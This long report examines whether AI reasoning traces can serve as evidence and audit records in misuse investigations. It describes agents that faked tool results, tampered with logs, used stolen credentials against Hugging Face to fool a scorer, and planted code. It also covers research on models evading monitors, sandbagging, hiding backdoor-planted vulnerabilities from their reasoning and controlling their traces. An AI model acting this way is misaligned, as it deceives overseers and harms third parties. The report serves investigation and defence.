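An agent that can tamper with the machine that records its tool calls may be able to tamper with the record. Network logs and the victim's logs are safer, provided that the agent can't reach them. The trace can also help investigators check the tool-call record. If the agent's reasoning refers to a result that the record doesn't contain, investigators should find out why.

Agents may not stay this candid in their traces, however. These agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they thought would look only at their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. An agent that expected a human investigator to read its trace would have a reason to write something different. The search for altered reasoning looked for agents that discussed altering it, so it would probably miss an agent that altered its reasoning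 without saying so.

The two reports also appear to conflict on whether the records were damaged. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be correct if OpenAI's monitors use a different log from those transcripts, or if OpenAI was referring to attempts to rewrite earlier entries, which the outside researchers also never saw succeed. OpenAI could settle this by explaining how each log is made and whether an agent can influence it.

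The problem could be worse in misuse cases. When a coding agent runs on a customer's computer, the provider receives the tool results from that computer, and a malicious customer may be able to fake them. The customer can't edit the provider's copy of the raw trace, because the provider's servers generate it, but the model's reasoning may rest on fake results.

### Gaps in the evidence

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some ended too early, and others lost recent entries when the agent's working environment reset to an earlier state. The researchers estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also couldn't rule out changes to the board itself. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained extensive access to the company's research infrastructure.

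The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated these from moments when an agent saw the time, for example by running a command that displays the date. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so errors are probably larger for actions far from any known time. Such errors can obscure which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent whose method spread, but the researchers couldn't exclude a timing error.

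The most troubling limit is that the researchers left so much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check. It missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another copy of the model reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless-sounding description. Its account of the case didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another analysis agent to review the case, that agent suggested that the first account may have made the behaviour sound too concerning. Wijk and colleagues found no case of GPT-5.6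 Sol lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

The agents' explanations may have persuaded GPT-5.6 Sol, just as an agent's excuses may have persuaded the monitor in the AISI simulation. The same precautions would apply here: using a model from another company and judging an agent's actions before reading its reasons. Neither precaution is proven, but both cost little compared with $400,000.

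The researchers could not use the internal model that had run most of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it. The most direct test of motive would have been to run the model again after telling it that nobody would check how it had obtained the flag. If it then submitted the flag and stopped, its belief about the scorer would very likely explain the attack. Without that test, the explanation depends on what the agents wrote, supported by what they did.

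OpenAI also limited the questions. The investigation covered seven, including one added at the company's request, for the period from 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 passages of raw reasoning. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

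Forlini points out that OpenAI's report does not include the prompt that its staff gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues summarise the instructions, which told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Because the full prompt is unpublished, readers cannot check this summary against it. In a misuse case, an investigator would want the prompt first, because it records what the person asked for.

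### Why nobody raised the alarm

OpenAI's report claims that the traces could have prevented the attack. Before the incident, the company's chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on internal coding agents, not research tests like these. According to the report, the monitoring in place by late August would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The replay that OpenAI published in October gave a similar result, but both findings benefited from hindsight.

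Reading the reasoning may not have been necessary. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI tried an existing product feature that reviews certain tool calls before they execute, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

An alert might not have been enough either, because OpenAI had already missed several chances to act:

- On about 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.
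- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders connected it to agents working on ExploitGym and using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic made the software service unavailable. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it.

OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, before the leaders in charge of incident response understood how significant the agents' communication was. By the next day, the agents had a new message board.

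The company now expects people who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule may matter as much as the monitor, because the people who received the June alert understood roughly what was happening and let it continue.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, which Küsters wrote for the think tank cep before OpenAI's report came out, criticised the reliance on traces. He argued that finding clear evidence in one trace is very different from raising a useful alert across millions of them, and that the first signs OpenAI could act on had come from its infrastructure. He also believed that a monitoring system designed for this behaviour had failed to detect it. OpenAI's later account suggests that the system mostly wasn't monitoring these runs, so the incident is weak evidence about how well it would have worked.

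His point about scale is stronger, but it depends on which activity the monitor covers. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Suppose there were 30,000, of which 1,200 used the message board, and a monitor had 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It would flag 1,080 of the agents that used the board and 288 others, so 79% of its flags would be correct. If the same 1,200 agents were scattered among three million runs, the monitor would raise almost 30,000 false alarms, and only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

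So the misbehaviour in this incident was probably common enough within one test for a decent monitor to find. The responders would not have needed all 1,080 flags, because a handful of confirmed cases should have been enough reason to stop the test. Küsters's objection applies much more to ordinary customer traffic, where misuse is rare and one person's session may be unrelated to the next.

### Using traces in misuse investigations

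If a person had ordered the attack on Hugging Face, an investigator would still have had to work out that person's motive from accounts, payments and messages, as in other criminal cases.

Traces could, however, help investigators tell which actions a person ordered and which the model took on its own. Wijk and colleagues could tell that some agents had joined the attack because another agent instructed them to, while others had joined to look for something useful. A similar analysis of the GTG-1002 campaign might show which targets and methods the hackers had chosen and which Claude had suggested. That difference should already matter to the developer and may eventually matter to courts.

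Traces could become more important to investigators. OpenAI's report predicts that criminals will deliberately use groups of cooperating agents. A person might then give one short instruction and leave hundreds of agents to plan the details. The prompt would reveal little, and most of the planning would be in the traces and the messages between agents. Investigators could use both only if the provider had kept them. If the criminal ran the agents on open-weight models on their own machines, investigators would have only what survived on those machines.

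Few cases would need or justify $400,000 of analysis. Investigators may have only one session to examine for the man who asks for a program to copy other people's passwords. A person reading at the same speed as before would take a little over 20 minutes to read Qwen3-32B's trace for its 12-line program.

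## Is the chain of thought a true account of how the model reached its output?

The chain of thought is not always a true account of how the model reached its output. A model can give one reason while something else determines its answer, and researchers have documented this since 2023. But a chain of thought that leaves out a reason may still contain steps the model used, and those steps are often what a defender needs. Most of the tests use multiple-choice questions, which involve neither misuse nor misbehaviour, so applying their results to harmful code takes some care.

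### The hint test

Researchers can't simply read a model's reasons from its internal numbers, so they test the chain of thought with hints. They ask the model the same question with and without a hint, and if the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

In an invented example, researchers ask a model which spoon heats up fastest in a bowl of soup: (A) wood, (B) steel, (C) plastic or (D) bone. Without a hint, the model writes that metal conducts heat well and picks B. The researchers then add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", wording that Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used in their tests for *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. If the model still picks B, the researchers drop the case. If it switches to C, they read the new trace, which counts as faithful if it mentions the professor and unfaithful if it leaves the professor out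 and argues that thin plastic warms quickly.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) argued from tests like this that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues damaged the written reasoning and measured whether the answer changed. Anthropic ran the hint test on reasoning models in April 2025. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

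Another Anthropic experiment rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers without mentioning that they had used the hints. This is a bigger concern for an investigator than omissions alone, because a false argument gives no sign that anything is missing.

A developer could run the same kind of test on a real misuse case. In the outline of the password program, the model wrote that an administrator might need it and carried on. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the man's claim about his job got him past a refusal. The developer could send the request a few dozen times each with and without the claim. If the model usually complies when the claim is included and refuses when it isn't, the claim changed the outcome, whatever the trace contains. The test requires the same version of the model, which may no longer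 be available, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack discovered.

### What an unmentioned hint can do

In a paper presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava say they think the hint test fails to distinguish unfaithful traces, which misrepresent how the model reached its answer, from incomplete ones, which leave something out. A network performs a vast number of calculations in parallel, so any account of them in a few paragraphs has to be incomplete.

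They first reproduced the usual result with three small open-weight models and three sets of questions. The hint was a professor's opinion, a label in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking one answer. In every combination, at least 80% of the traces counted as unfaithful under the hint test.

They then put the "unfaithful" traces through two other tests. In the first, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. A trace passed if the answer changed, because its text must then have been contributing to the answer. More than 20% of the traces passed in many settings, and 60% did in the best one. With two larger models, up to 72% passed, but with one exception, hardly any did when the hint was in the metadata. In the second test, they made the model unlearn a single written step and checked whether its answer changed when it answered without a trace. For the smallest model, at least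 half the traces they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

A further experiment measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the written steps. It involved swapping traces between the two versions of a question, as in this invented continuation of the spoon example:

| Question | Trace | Probability of answering C |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 5% |
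| With the hint | Written without the hint | 25% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint, but not mentioning it | 45% |

Adding the hint while keeping the old trace raises the probability by 20 percentage points, which is the direct effect. Keeping the original question but using the new trace raises it by 40 points, which is the indirect effect. Most of the professor's influence here comes through the argument about thin plastic, even though that argument never mentions him.

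With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on every set of questions. So the text influenced the answer and was not just a justification written afterward. The metadata hint, which gives the answer away directly, affected the models' answers mostly without going through the text. But with that hint, the traces of one larger model, Qwen3-32B, made the hinted answer less likely.

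Their remaining argument is weaker. If a trace is merely incomplete, they reason, then sampling more traces should eventually produce one that mentions the hint. They estimated the chance of getting at least one such trace in k attempts:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

n is the number of sampled traces that led to the hinted answer, c is the number of those traces that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With the professor hint, one of the three small models scored about 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. But the score can never fall as k grows. If each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the score would already be 0.89 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the score hardly rose for the other two kinds of hint, which suggests a real difference between the kinds. But an investigator usually has only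 one trace, and in this example it would have an 87% chance of omitting the hint.

Their results also depend on a language model that was poor at judging whether a trace mentioned the hint. Against human labels, it had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so its verdicts on individual traces were often wrong. The errors roughly cancel in the totals, since the true number of mentions would be only about 1.16 times the number it reported. The researchers repeated their first two tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions held.

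For harmful code, the reply matters more than the original finding. The hint test measures whether a model reports why it preferred one answer, but a defender usually cares more about what the model planned to build, which can be compared with the finished program. A defender who needs to know why the model complied has to rerun the request, because the program doesn't show the reason.

METR argued in 2025 that an unfaithful trace can still be informative. In the study by Baker and colleagues, for example, the monitor caught cheating agents because they wrote about cheating, and it didn't need a complete account of what caused the cheating. A trace could fail the hint test and still be very good for detection, so the low scores from 2025 are a stronger objection to using traces to explain misuse than to using them to detect it.

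### When a model has to write its steps down

Some reasoning may be hard for a model to leave out because the model needs to write it down to finish the task. This idea is central to Korbak and colleagues' case for monitoring. Emmons and colleagues tested it in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) and found that models had difficulty evading monitors when the task required them to reason in text.

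The condition depends on a task's depth rather than its difficulty in general. Depth is the number of steps that have to happen in order because each needs the result of the one before. Suppose a parcel passes through several depots, and the record at each depot shows only the next one. Finding the sixth depot requires finding the first five. As the route gets longer, a model with a fixed number of layers will eventually run out of layers unless it writes down its progress. Looking up a thousand unrelated parcels is long but not deep, because a network can do all the lookups at the same time.

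The number of steps a model can complete without writing anything can be quite low. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements on a puzzle of this kind, in which fine-tuned language models managed up to four steps and a frontier model managed six. In the paper's own experiments, two small models with special training managed 15 and 18 steps, so the earlier limit depended a good deal on how developers had trained the models.

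### Which harmful coding tasks are deep enough?

A long program doesn't necessarily require deep reasoning. The password program consists of familiar parts, and many programs on the internet do something similar for legitimate purposes. Because code is text, a model that writes no trace can still use the first lines of a program to work out the later ones. Qwen3-32B succeeded on Huang and colleagues' code-writing tasks with its reasoning switched off, which suggests that much everyday programming doesn't need a trace.

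The table gives a rough sorting of harmful tasks. It is a judgement drawn from these studies, not a measurement.

| Task | Is it deep? | Where the steps would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a short program of a familiar kind | Probably not | In the program itself |
| Repairing a program that doesn't work | Often, since each attempt depends on the last error | Partly in the tool outputs |
| Finding an unknown flaw in a large piece of software | Probably | In the trace or the tool calls |
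| Running a break-in over several days | Yes | Across the trace, tool calls and notes |

The right-hand column matters because the argument shows only that intermediate results must appear somewhere in the text, not necessarily in the chain of thought. The Indian newspaper Financial Express, in *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* (2026), reports that some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks, run at the highest reasoning settings, contained no chain-of-thought tokens, only tool calls. An attack has many steps, but the model can track its progress through the tool results, which are added to the text it reads. A monitor that reads actions would still have had many tool calls to examine.

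Ashuach and colleagues cite a 2026 study of sabotage by Arike and colleagues. The attempts that most often got past monitors in that study were simple ones, which a model could manage without writing down any reasoning. The study covered misbehaviour, but the same should apply to misuse, where a user may want only a few lines changed.

A model can do even a deep task without writing down what the work is for. A model following the parcel needs to record the current depot, but not who wants the parcel or why. A model searching a program for a flaw may have to write about memory and file formats, but it doesn't need to mention that the user plans to rob someone. The necessity argument therefore doesn't show that the chain of thought will reveal the user's purpose, which is what a defender looking for misuse would most like to find.

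### A model trained to leave no sign

Ashuach and colleagues (Technion and Google Research) report that a model specially trained to follow a rule planted a vulnerability in 99% of held-out files with no sign of it in its reasoning. The ordinary model, when told the same rule, could not follow it without revealing it in its reasoning. The necessity argument therefore held only for the ordinary model.

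In a related test, the altered model approved or declined loans according to a hidden rule, and its trace justified each decision using the applicant's finances. When the researchers replaced the trace with one that supported the opposite decision, the decision stayed the same. This is nearly the opposite of Zaman and Srivastava's result, in which changing the trace changed the answer. Evidently some traces affect the answer and others don't, and it may not be possible to tell which by reading them alone.

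The finding has limits. Someone has to deliberately make such a model and know the hidden steps in advance. The experiments don't show that the ability arises in ordinary training. They used one model of nine billion parameters and artificial tasks, and the trace monitors were two commercial models, each with one set of instructions. The vulnerability was still in the code, where a reviewer or a testing tool might find it. The researchers add that the hidden steps remained in the model's internal states, so an activation probe might detect them.

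This threat is unusual for misuse because the victim would be the model's user. A customer who only sends prompts to a provider's model can't retrain it, but someone who publishes an altered open-weight model can. An honest programmer could then download that model and be reassured by its trace. Companies that use open-weight models for programming should therefore test the code itself, even if the accompanying reasoning looks sensible.

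### Can a model control its trace on request?

If a model can write a misleading trace when asked, it can do so without being altered. In March 2026 OpenAI and researchers at three universities published CoT-Control, a set of tests that measures this ability. Each task includes an instruction about the trace, such as not using the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. Controllability is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

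Most models were very bad at controlling their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a range from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives the top of the range as about 15.4%. One report gives more than 13,000 tasks and the other more than 14,000, so they may have used different versions of the study. Control was rare in both reports, but by The Decoder's figures, the same models followed such instructions in 37.8% to 69.3% of their final answers.

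In one failure, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the term "XOR" but used it, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by four percentage points at most. OpenAI concluded at the time that models' reasoning was "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

That conclusion soon needed revising. The table combines figures that The Decoder and Financial Express took from OpenAI's later system cards.

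| Model | Length of trace | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

The first two rows are not directly comparable with the others because their trace lengths differ. Ten thousand characters of English is roughly 2,500 tokens, and the March study found that longer traces are harder to control. But the last three rows use the same length, and control rose across them from almost nothing to well over half.

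The cause is uncertain. In the March study, reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. The two studies may have examined different kinds of training, or the effect may change as models improve.

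A model that can control its chain of thought may still be unable to fool a monitor with it. Avoiding one word is much easier than planning a theft in innocent language. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI's November study found that in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors. The researchers treat controllability as an indirect sign of risk.

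These tests are closer to misuse than to model misbehaviour, because a person gives the instruction to change the trace. A customer might ask the model to keep anything incriminating out of its trace, and newer models are more likely to succeed. But the provider could read that request in the prompt, and few honest customers would have a reason to make it. If a model tidied its trace without being asked, there would be no such request for the provider to find.

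### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Astra's monitorability appears to have fallen mainly because of what its traces omit. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra, at its release in September 2026, as less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. It also reported no evidence of steganography, meaning reasoning hidden inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. The words Astra does write therefore seem to mean roughly what they appear to mean.

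When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being noticed, and it could sometimes carry out assigned sabotage undetected. OpenAI suggests that this risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That is only slightly reassuring about misuse, because many harmful requests, including the one for the password program, need little reasoning. The simulated attacks without any chain of thought also show that a high reasoning setting lets a model write more reasoning but doesn't require it to.

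OpenAI presents Astra as better behaved overall, partly because it drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the monitor in that simulation relied on traces, some of the apparent improvement could come from Astra's traces being harder to monitor, since a model that writes less incriminating text tends to draw fewer flags even if it behaves no better. Reviewing only the actions in a sample of the unflagged tasks would help to settle this.

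Public discussion has focused on Astra's design. A looped design, also known as recurrent depth, passes information through some of the network's layers more than once before the model writes each token. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, explains that a model that uses 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, with less memory. Looping adds depth, so by the parcel argument the model can take more steps before it has to write one down.

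The Information, a technology publication, first reported that Astra used a looped design. According to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said the company had limited the looping so that the reasoning remained legible, which amounts to confirming that Astra uses some looping. Pachocki later said the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He promised more detail, but in December outside writers still described the design as "reportedly" looped.

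Looped models can still write a chain of thought, and Astra does. Kahn therefore goes too far when he writes that their only natural-language output is the final answer. The machine-learning writer Raschka points out that reusing layers does not suppress the visible text. It adds computation before each token, so the model may need fewer reasoning tokens, and a larger ordinary model would have the same effect.

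Astra can do a lot without writing out a chain of thought. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task this way were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If a model completed 20% of such tasks, one with 8.6 times the odds would complete 68%. Astra's depth, at most twice that of a model from 2023, seems unlikely to explain all of that.

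OpenAI's November study supports a broader explanation. It found that some design changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but so does lower perplexity in the base model. The base model is the model before its later training, and lower perplexity means it predicts text better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity correlates strongly with better reasoning without a chain of thought. Every developer tries to lower perplexity, since that is close to the basic aim of training a language model. Banning looped designs would therefore at best slow the loss of written reasoning. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

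Developers might be able to recover some of the monitorability they have lost. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. It needs no monitor, so it avoids the kind of pressure that taught Baker and colleagues' agent to hide its intentions. It improved monitorability in all three models they tried, whose traces others had made less useful, either deliberately or incidentally. But a trace can predict the output well without describing what caused it, so the method looks more promising for detection than for explanation. It would also have to work on models like Astra to change the overall trend.

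Developers could also choose smaller models with longer chains of thought. Inc. Russia cites earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a more powerful one with a short chain. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing power, so a company serving millions of requests would keep paying more to run it.

### What an investigator may infer

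A trace that states a harmful plan is fairly strong evidence of misuse, because a model is unlikely to make one up. The investigator still has to rule out innocent explanations. The model may have described the plan only to reject it, or the user may have been writing a novel or doing legitimate security testing. The plan also doesn't show that the model carried it out or that the user asked for every part of it. The investigator should be able to settle most of these questions from the prompt and the code.

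A trace without a harmful plan is much weaker evidence of innocence. The user may have deceived the model, the task may have been too simple to need written reasoning, or the model may have left out the purpose. Caution in a trace is also weak evidence of innocence, since it can be performative.

An example with invented numbers shows how unequal the two inferences are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flagged sessions (10%) are misuse, and 2% of the innocent sessions have a trace that appears to state a harmful plan. The table compares a model that states the plan in 60% of misuse cases with a less monitorable one that does so in 20%.

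| Misuse cases in which the trace states the plan | Chance of misuse if the trace states a plan | Chance of misuse if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 4% |
| 20% | 53% | 8% |

With the first model, finding a plan raises the estimated probability of misuse from 10% to 77%, while finding none lowers it only to 4%. With the second, finding a plan is still considerable evidence of misuse, but finding none is almost no evidence against it. As models write less, investigators will lose the ability to clear people before they lose the ability to incriminate them.

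The significance of a missing plan also depends on the task. A missing plan is unremarkable if the model wrote a 12-line program. But if it spent hours finding its way into an unfamiliar system, a long trace that never mentions the target would be odd, and the investigator should look for missing records or a false story in the prompt. Investigators should also record empty traces separately from harmless-looking ones, because an empty trace may mean only that the model didn't need to write anything.

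## Who can read the traces, and do they make a sound audit record?

When a model runs on a company's servers, the company can read the raw trace, but almost everyone else has to ask for it. This makes auditing harder, because an audit is supposed to check the company's account independently. Raw traces could still make a good audit record, but the company would have to store them more carefully than ordinary chat logs and let outsiders read them with their own tools.

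### What each defender can read

Suppose the man who wants other people's passwords uses a coding assistant sold by a small software company, which rents its model from a large provider. Several groups might later try to find out what happened.

| Defender | Prompts and answers | Raw trace |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes, while it keeps them | Yes, while it keeps it |
| Business customer (the software company) | Yes, from its own product | No, at most a summary |
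| Victims' response team | Only what the attacker leaves behind | No |
| Outside evaluator | By agreement with the provider | By agreement, often with conditions |
| Regulator | Where the law lets it demand them | Only if the provider kept it |

The software company knows who the man is, while the provider has the trace but may know him only as one of the software company's many users. The victims' response team has neither his identity nor the trace, and may not know that a model was involved. It can still learn a lot from its own records. Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

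The provider has the most access to the traces. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and its internal monitoring of GPT-6 Astra covers the chain of thought. Customers' access varies by developer.

| Developer | What the customer sees | Who can keep the raw trace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (hosted models) | A summary | OpenAI |
| Anthropic (Claude) | A summary, which the newest models give only on request | Anthropic |
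| Google (Gemini) | A summary | Google |
| DeepSeek (R1, on the customer's own machine) | The raw trace | The customer |

How long a raw trace survives is harder to establish. OpenAI's 2025 developer documentation gave 30 days as the usual limit for its abuse-monitoring logs, and Google's gave 55 days for Gemini prompts and outputs. Both figures are maximums that protect customers' privacy, but an auditor needs a minimum retention period that covers the raw trace as well as the prompts and answers.

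The provider may not store the trace. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI can give the customer's software the reasoning as an encrypted block, which the software sends back with each new request. The model can then continue its work without OpenAI keeping a copy. This protects privacy, but it can leave the only lasting copy with a customer who can't read it. In a misuse case, that customer may be a criminal with reason to delete it.

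### The open-weight paradox

Whoever runs an open-weight model can record its full raw trace, but nobody else can. A hospital that runs one can keep the traces for as long as it likes and show them to any auditor, which is more than the large providers offer their customers. But a criminal running the same model at home is the only person who can read its traces, and he doesn't have to save them.

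Open-weight models have helped researchers far more than they have helped anyone investigating a crime. Researchers could generate traces with these models themselves, and most of what they know about the contents of harmful traces comes from doing so. Defenders can use that work to learn what to look for, but they still don't have the trace from the case they are investigating.

Some criminals will rent an open-weight model from a hosting company instead of buying a powerful computer. The hosting company could then log the traces, much as a large provider could. Police might also recover traces from a seized computer, but they would have to consider whether the owner had edited them.

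Open weights help investigators check whether a trace is genuine. An investigator who has the same model and the full prompt can calculate how likely the model was to write each word of the trace. A passage that a person had inserted might stand out as very unlikely. This check wouldn't detect a deletion that left the remaining text sounding natural, or a false trace that the same model had written, so passing it wouldn't prove that a trace was genuine.

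### Why developers hide raw traces

When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it explained why it hid the model's chain of thought. PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'* quotes the company as having weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". OpenAI also warned users who asked the model about its reasoning that they might lose access. In *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, Landymore quotes the developer Simon Willison, who called it "a big step backwards" to hide how a model had evaluated his prompt.

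The competitive reason has since become partly a safety reason. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. A company that does this without permission can copy many of the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. A Frontier Model Forum brief counts methods that use the chain of thought among the most urgent distillation threats.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes an internal study of how much the raw trace adds to a student model's training. Two copies of the same student learned from a teacher model's work on programming and defensive security. One received the exact reasoning, and the other received the answers, summaries and tool interactions that users normally see. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student with the exact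 reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it stayed ahead only at the highest amount of computing tested, and the other student did better at lower amounts.

So raw traces help someone copy a model, but perhaps less than you would expect given that developers keep them secret. OpenAI ran the study itself and has a commercial interest in the answer.

In July 2026 OpenAI recorded 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users to extract hidden reasoning traces, and it linked the core of the campaign to people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each user averaged only about four attempts, so a provider examining accounts separately could easily have missed the pattern. Moonshot has denied building its models this way. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that later accusations rest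 largely on anonymous sources and that no published server logs support them.

*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) and other studies found that outsiders could partly expose hidden reasoning traces. Providers have responded with stronger defences. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic claims that its new safeguards cut the data that copiers collect by around 90% to 99%.

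Developers also have reasons to withhold traces that have less to do with competitors. OpenAI noted in 2025 that raw traces may contain harmful material and that training them to look presentable could teach a model to hide its intentions.

### Who gains from visible traces

If every user could read raw traces, attackers would probably gain more than defenders. Someone training a copy of the model would get better data, and someone whose request was refused might still find part of a harmful program in the trace. Once a criminal runs a copied model on his own machine, no provider can monitor it or keep its traces, so restricting access to traces now may preserve evidence in future cases.

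Honest customers lose useful evidence when they can see only a summary of the trace. If a business's agent follows malicious instructions planted in a web page, the business could find the cause quickly in the raw trace, but a summary might omit it. The provider could reduce this loss by monitoring the raw trace itself and alerting the business.

The reasons for withholding traces from the public justify conditions on an auditor's access, but not refusing it. A competitor could get little training data from a vetted investigator who has a few hundred traces on a secure computer. Auditors would need to handle any harmful content carefully. A developer might feel pressure to train the model to write traces that please their readers, but it can avoid that pressure by keeping auditors' reactions out of training.

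### Conditions on METR and the UK institute

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues at METR unusually good access after the attack on Hugging Face, but limited what they could publish. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but they could publish only 30 and had to paraphrase others. They put the paraphrases in curly brackets and used angle brackets where they weren't sure what the agent had meant.

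A paraphrase can preserve a fact but lose evidence of how the agent treated it. One agent's discovery of the others is paraphrased as "The fetched paths of other users are in the cache. This is important." Another agent's discovery appears in its original words, beginning "OH MY GOD!" Readers can get some idea of the second agent's reaction from the quotation, but for the first they have to trust the researchers' choice of words.

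OpenAI gave intellectual property as the reason for the limit. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because 100 short passages are far too few to train a competing model. The company may also have worried that the passages would reveal something about how it trains its models. The researchers certify at the front of their report that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This limits the damage, because readers who can't see the missing material have an outsider's word on whether it matters.

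OpenAI temporarily required the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to process full traces only with OpenAI's models. Exame reports that AISI considered its evaluations less effective and less comparable as a result. If AISI processes one company's traces with one model and another company's traces with a different model, a difference in the results could come from the models used to process the traces.

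This restriction seems more damaging than the limit on METR's quotations. An auditor needs an AI reader when the evidence would take people decades to read, and a reader from the same family as the model being audited may share its blind spots. OpenAI may have feared that a rival's model would expose the traces to the rival. If so, AISI could run another developer's open-weight model on a computer inside OpenAI, so that the traces would never leave the building. AISI could also test any reader it had to use by planting violations in the records and counting how many the reader found.

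### What an audit record needs

A sound audit record should be complete and protected from changes, with a timestamp for each step. The developer also has to keep it long enough, let independent reviewers read it, and connect the reasoning to the actions that followed. Neither raw traces nor summaries are sufficient alone. Raw traces do better on completeness, integrity and the link to actions, while summaries are easier to keep and share.

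| Requirement | Raw trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Holds all the written reasoning, but no latent reasoning | Leaves out most of the text |
| Integrity | Good, if the provider seals it immediately | Poor, without the raw trace to check it against |
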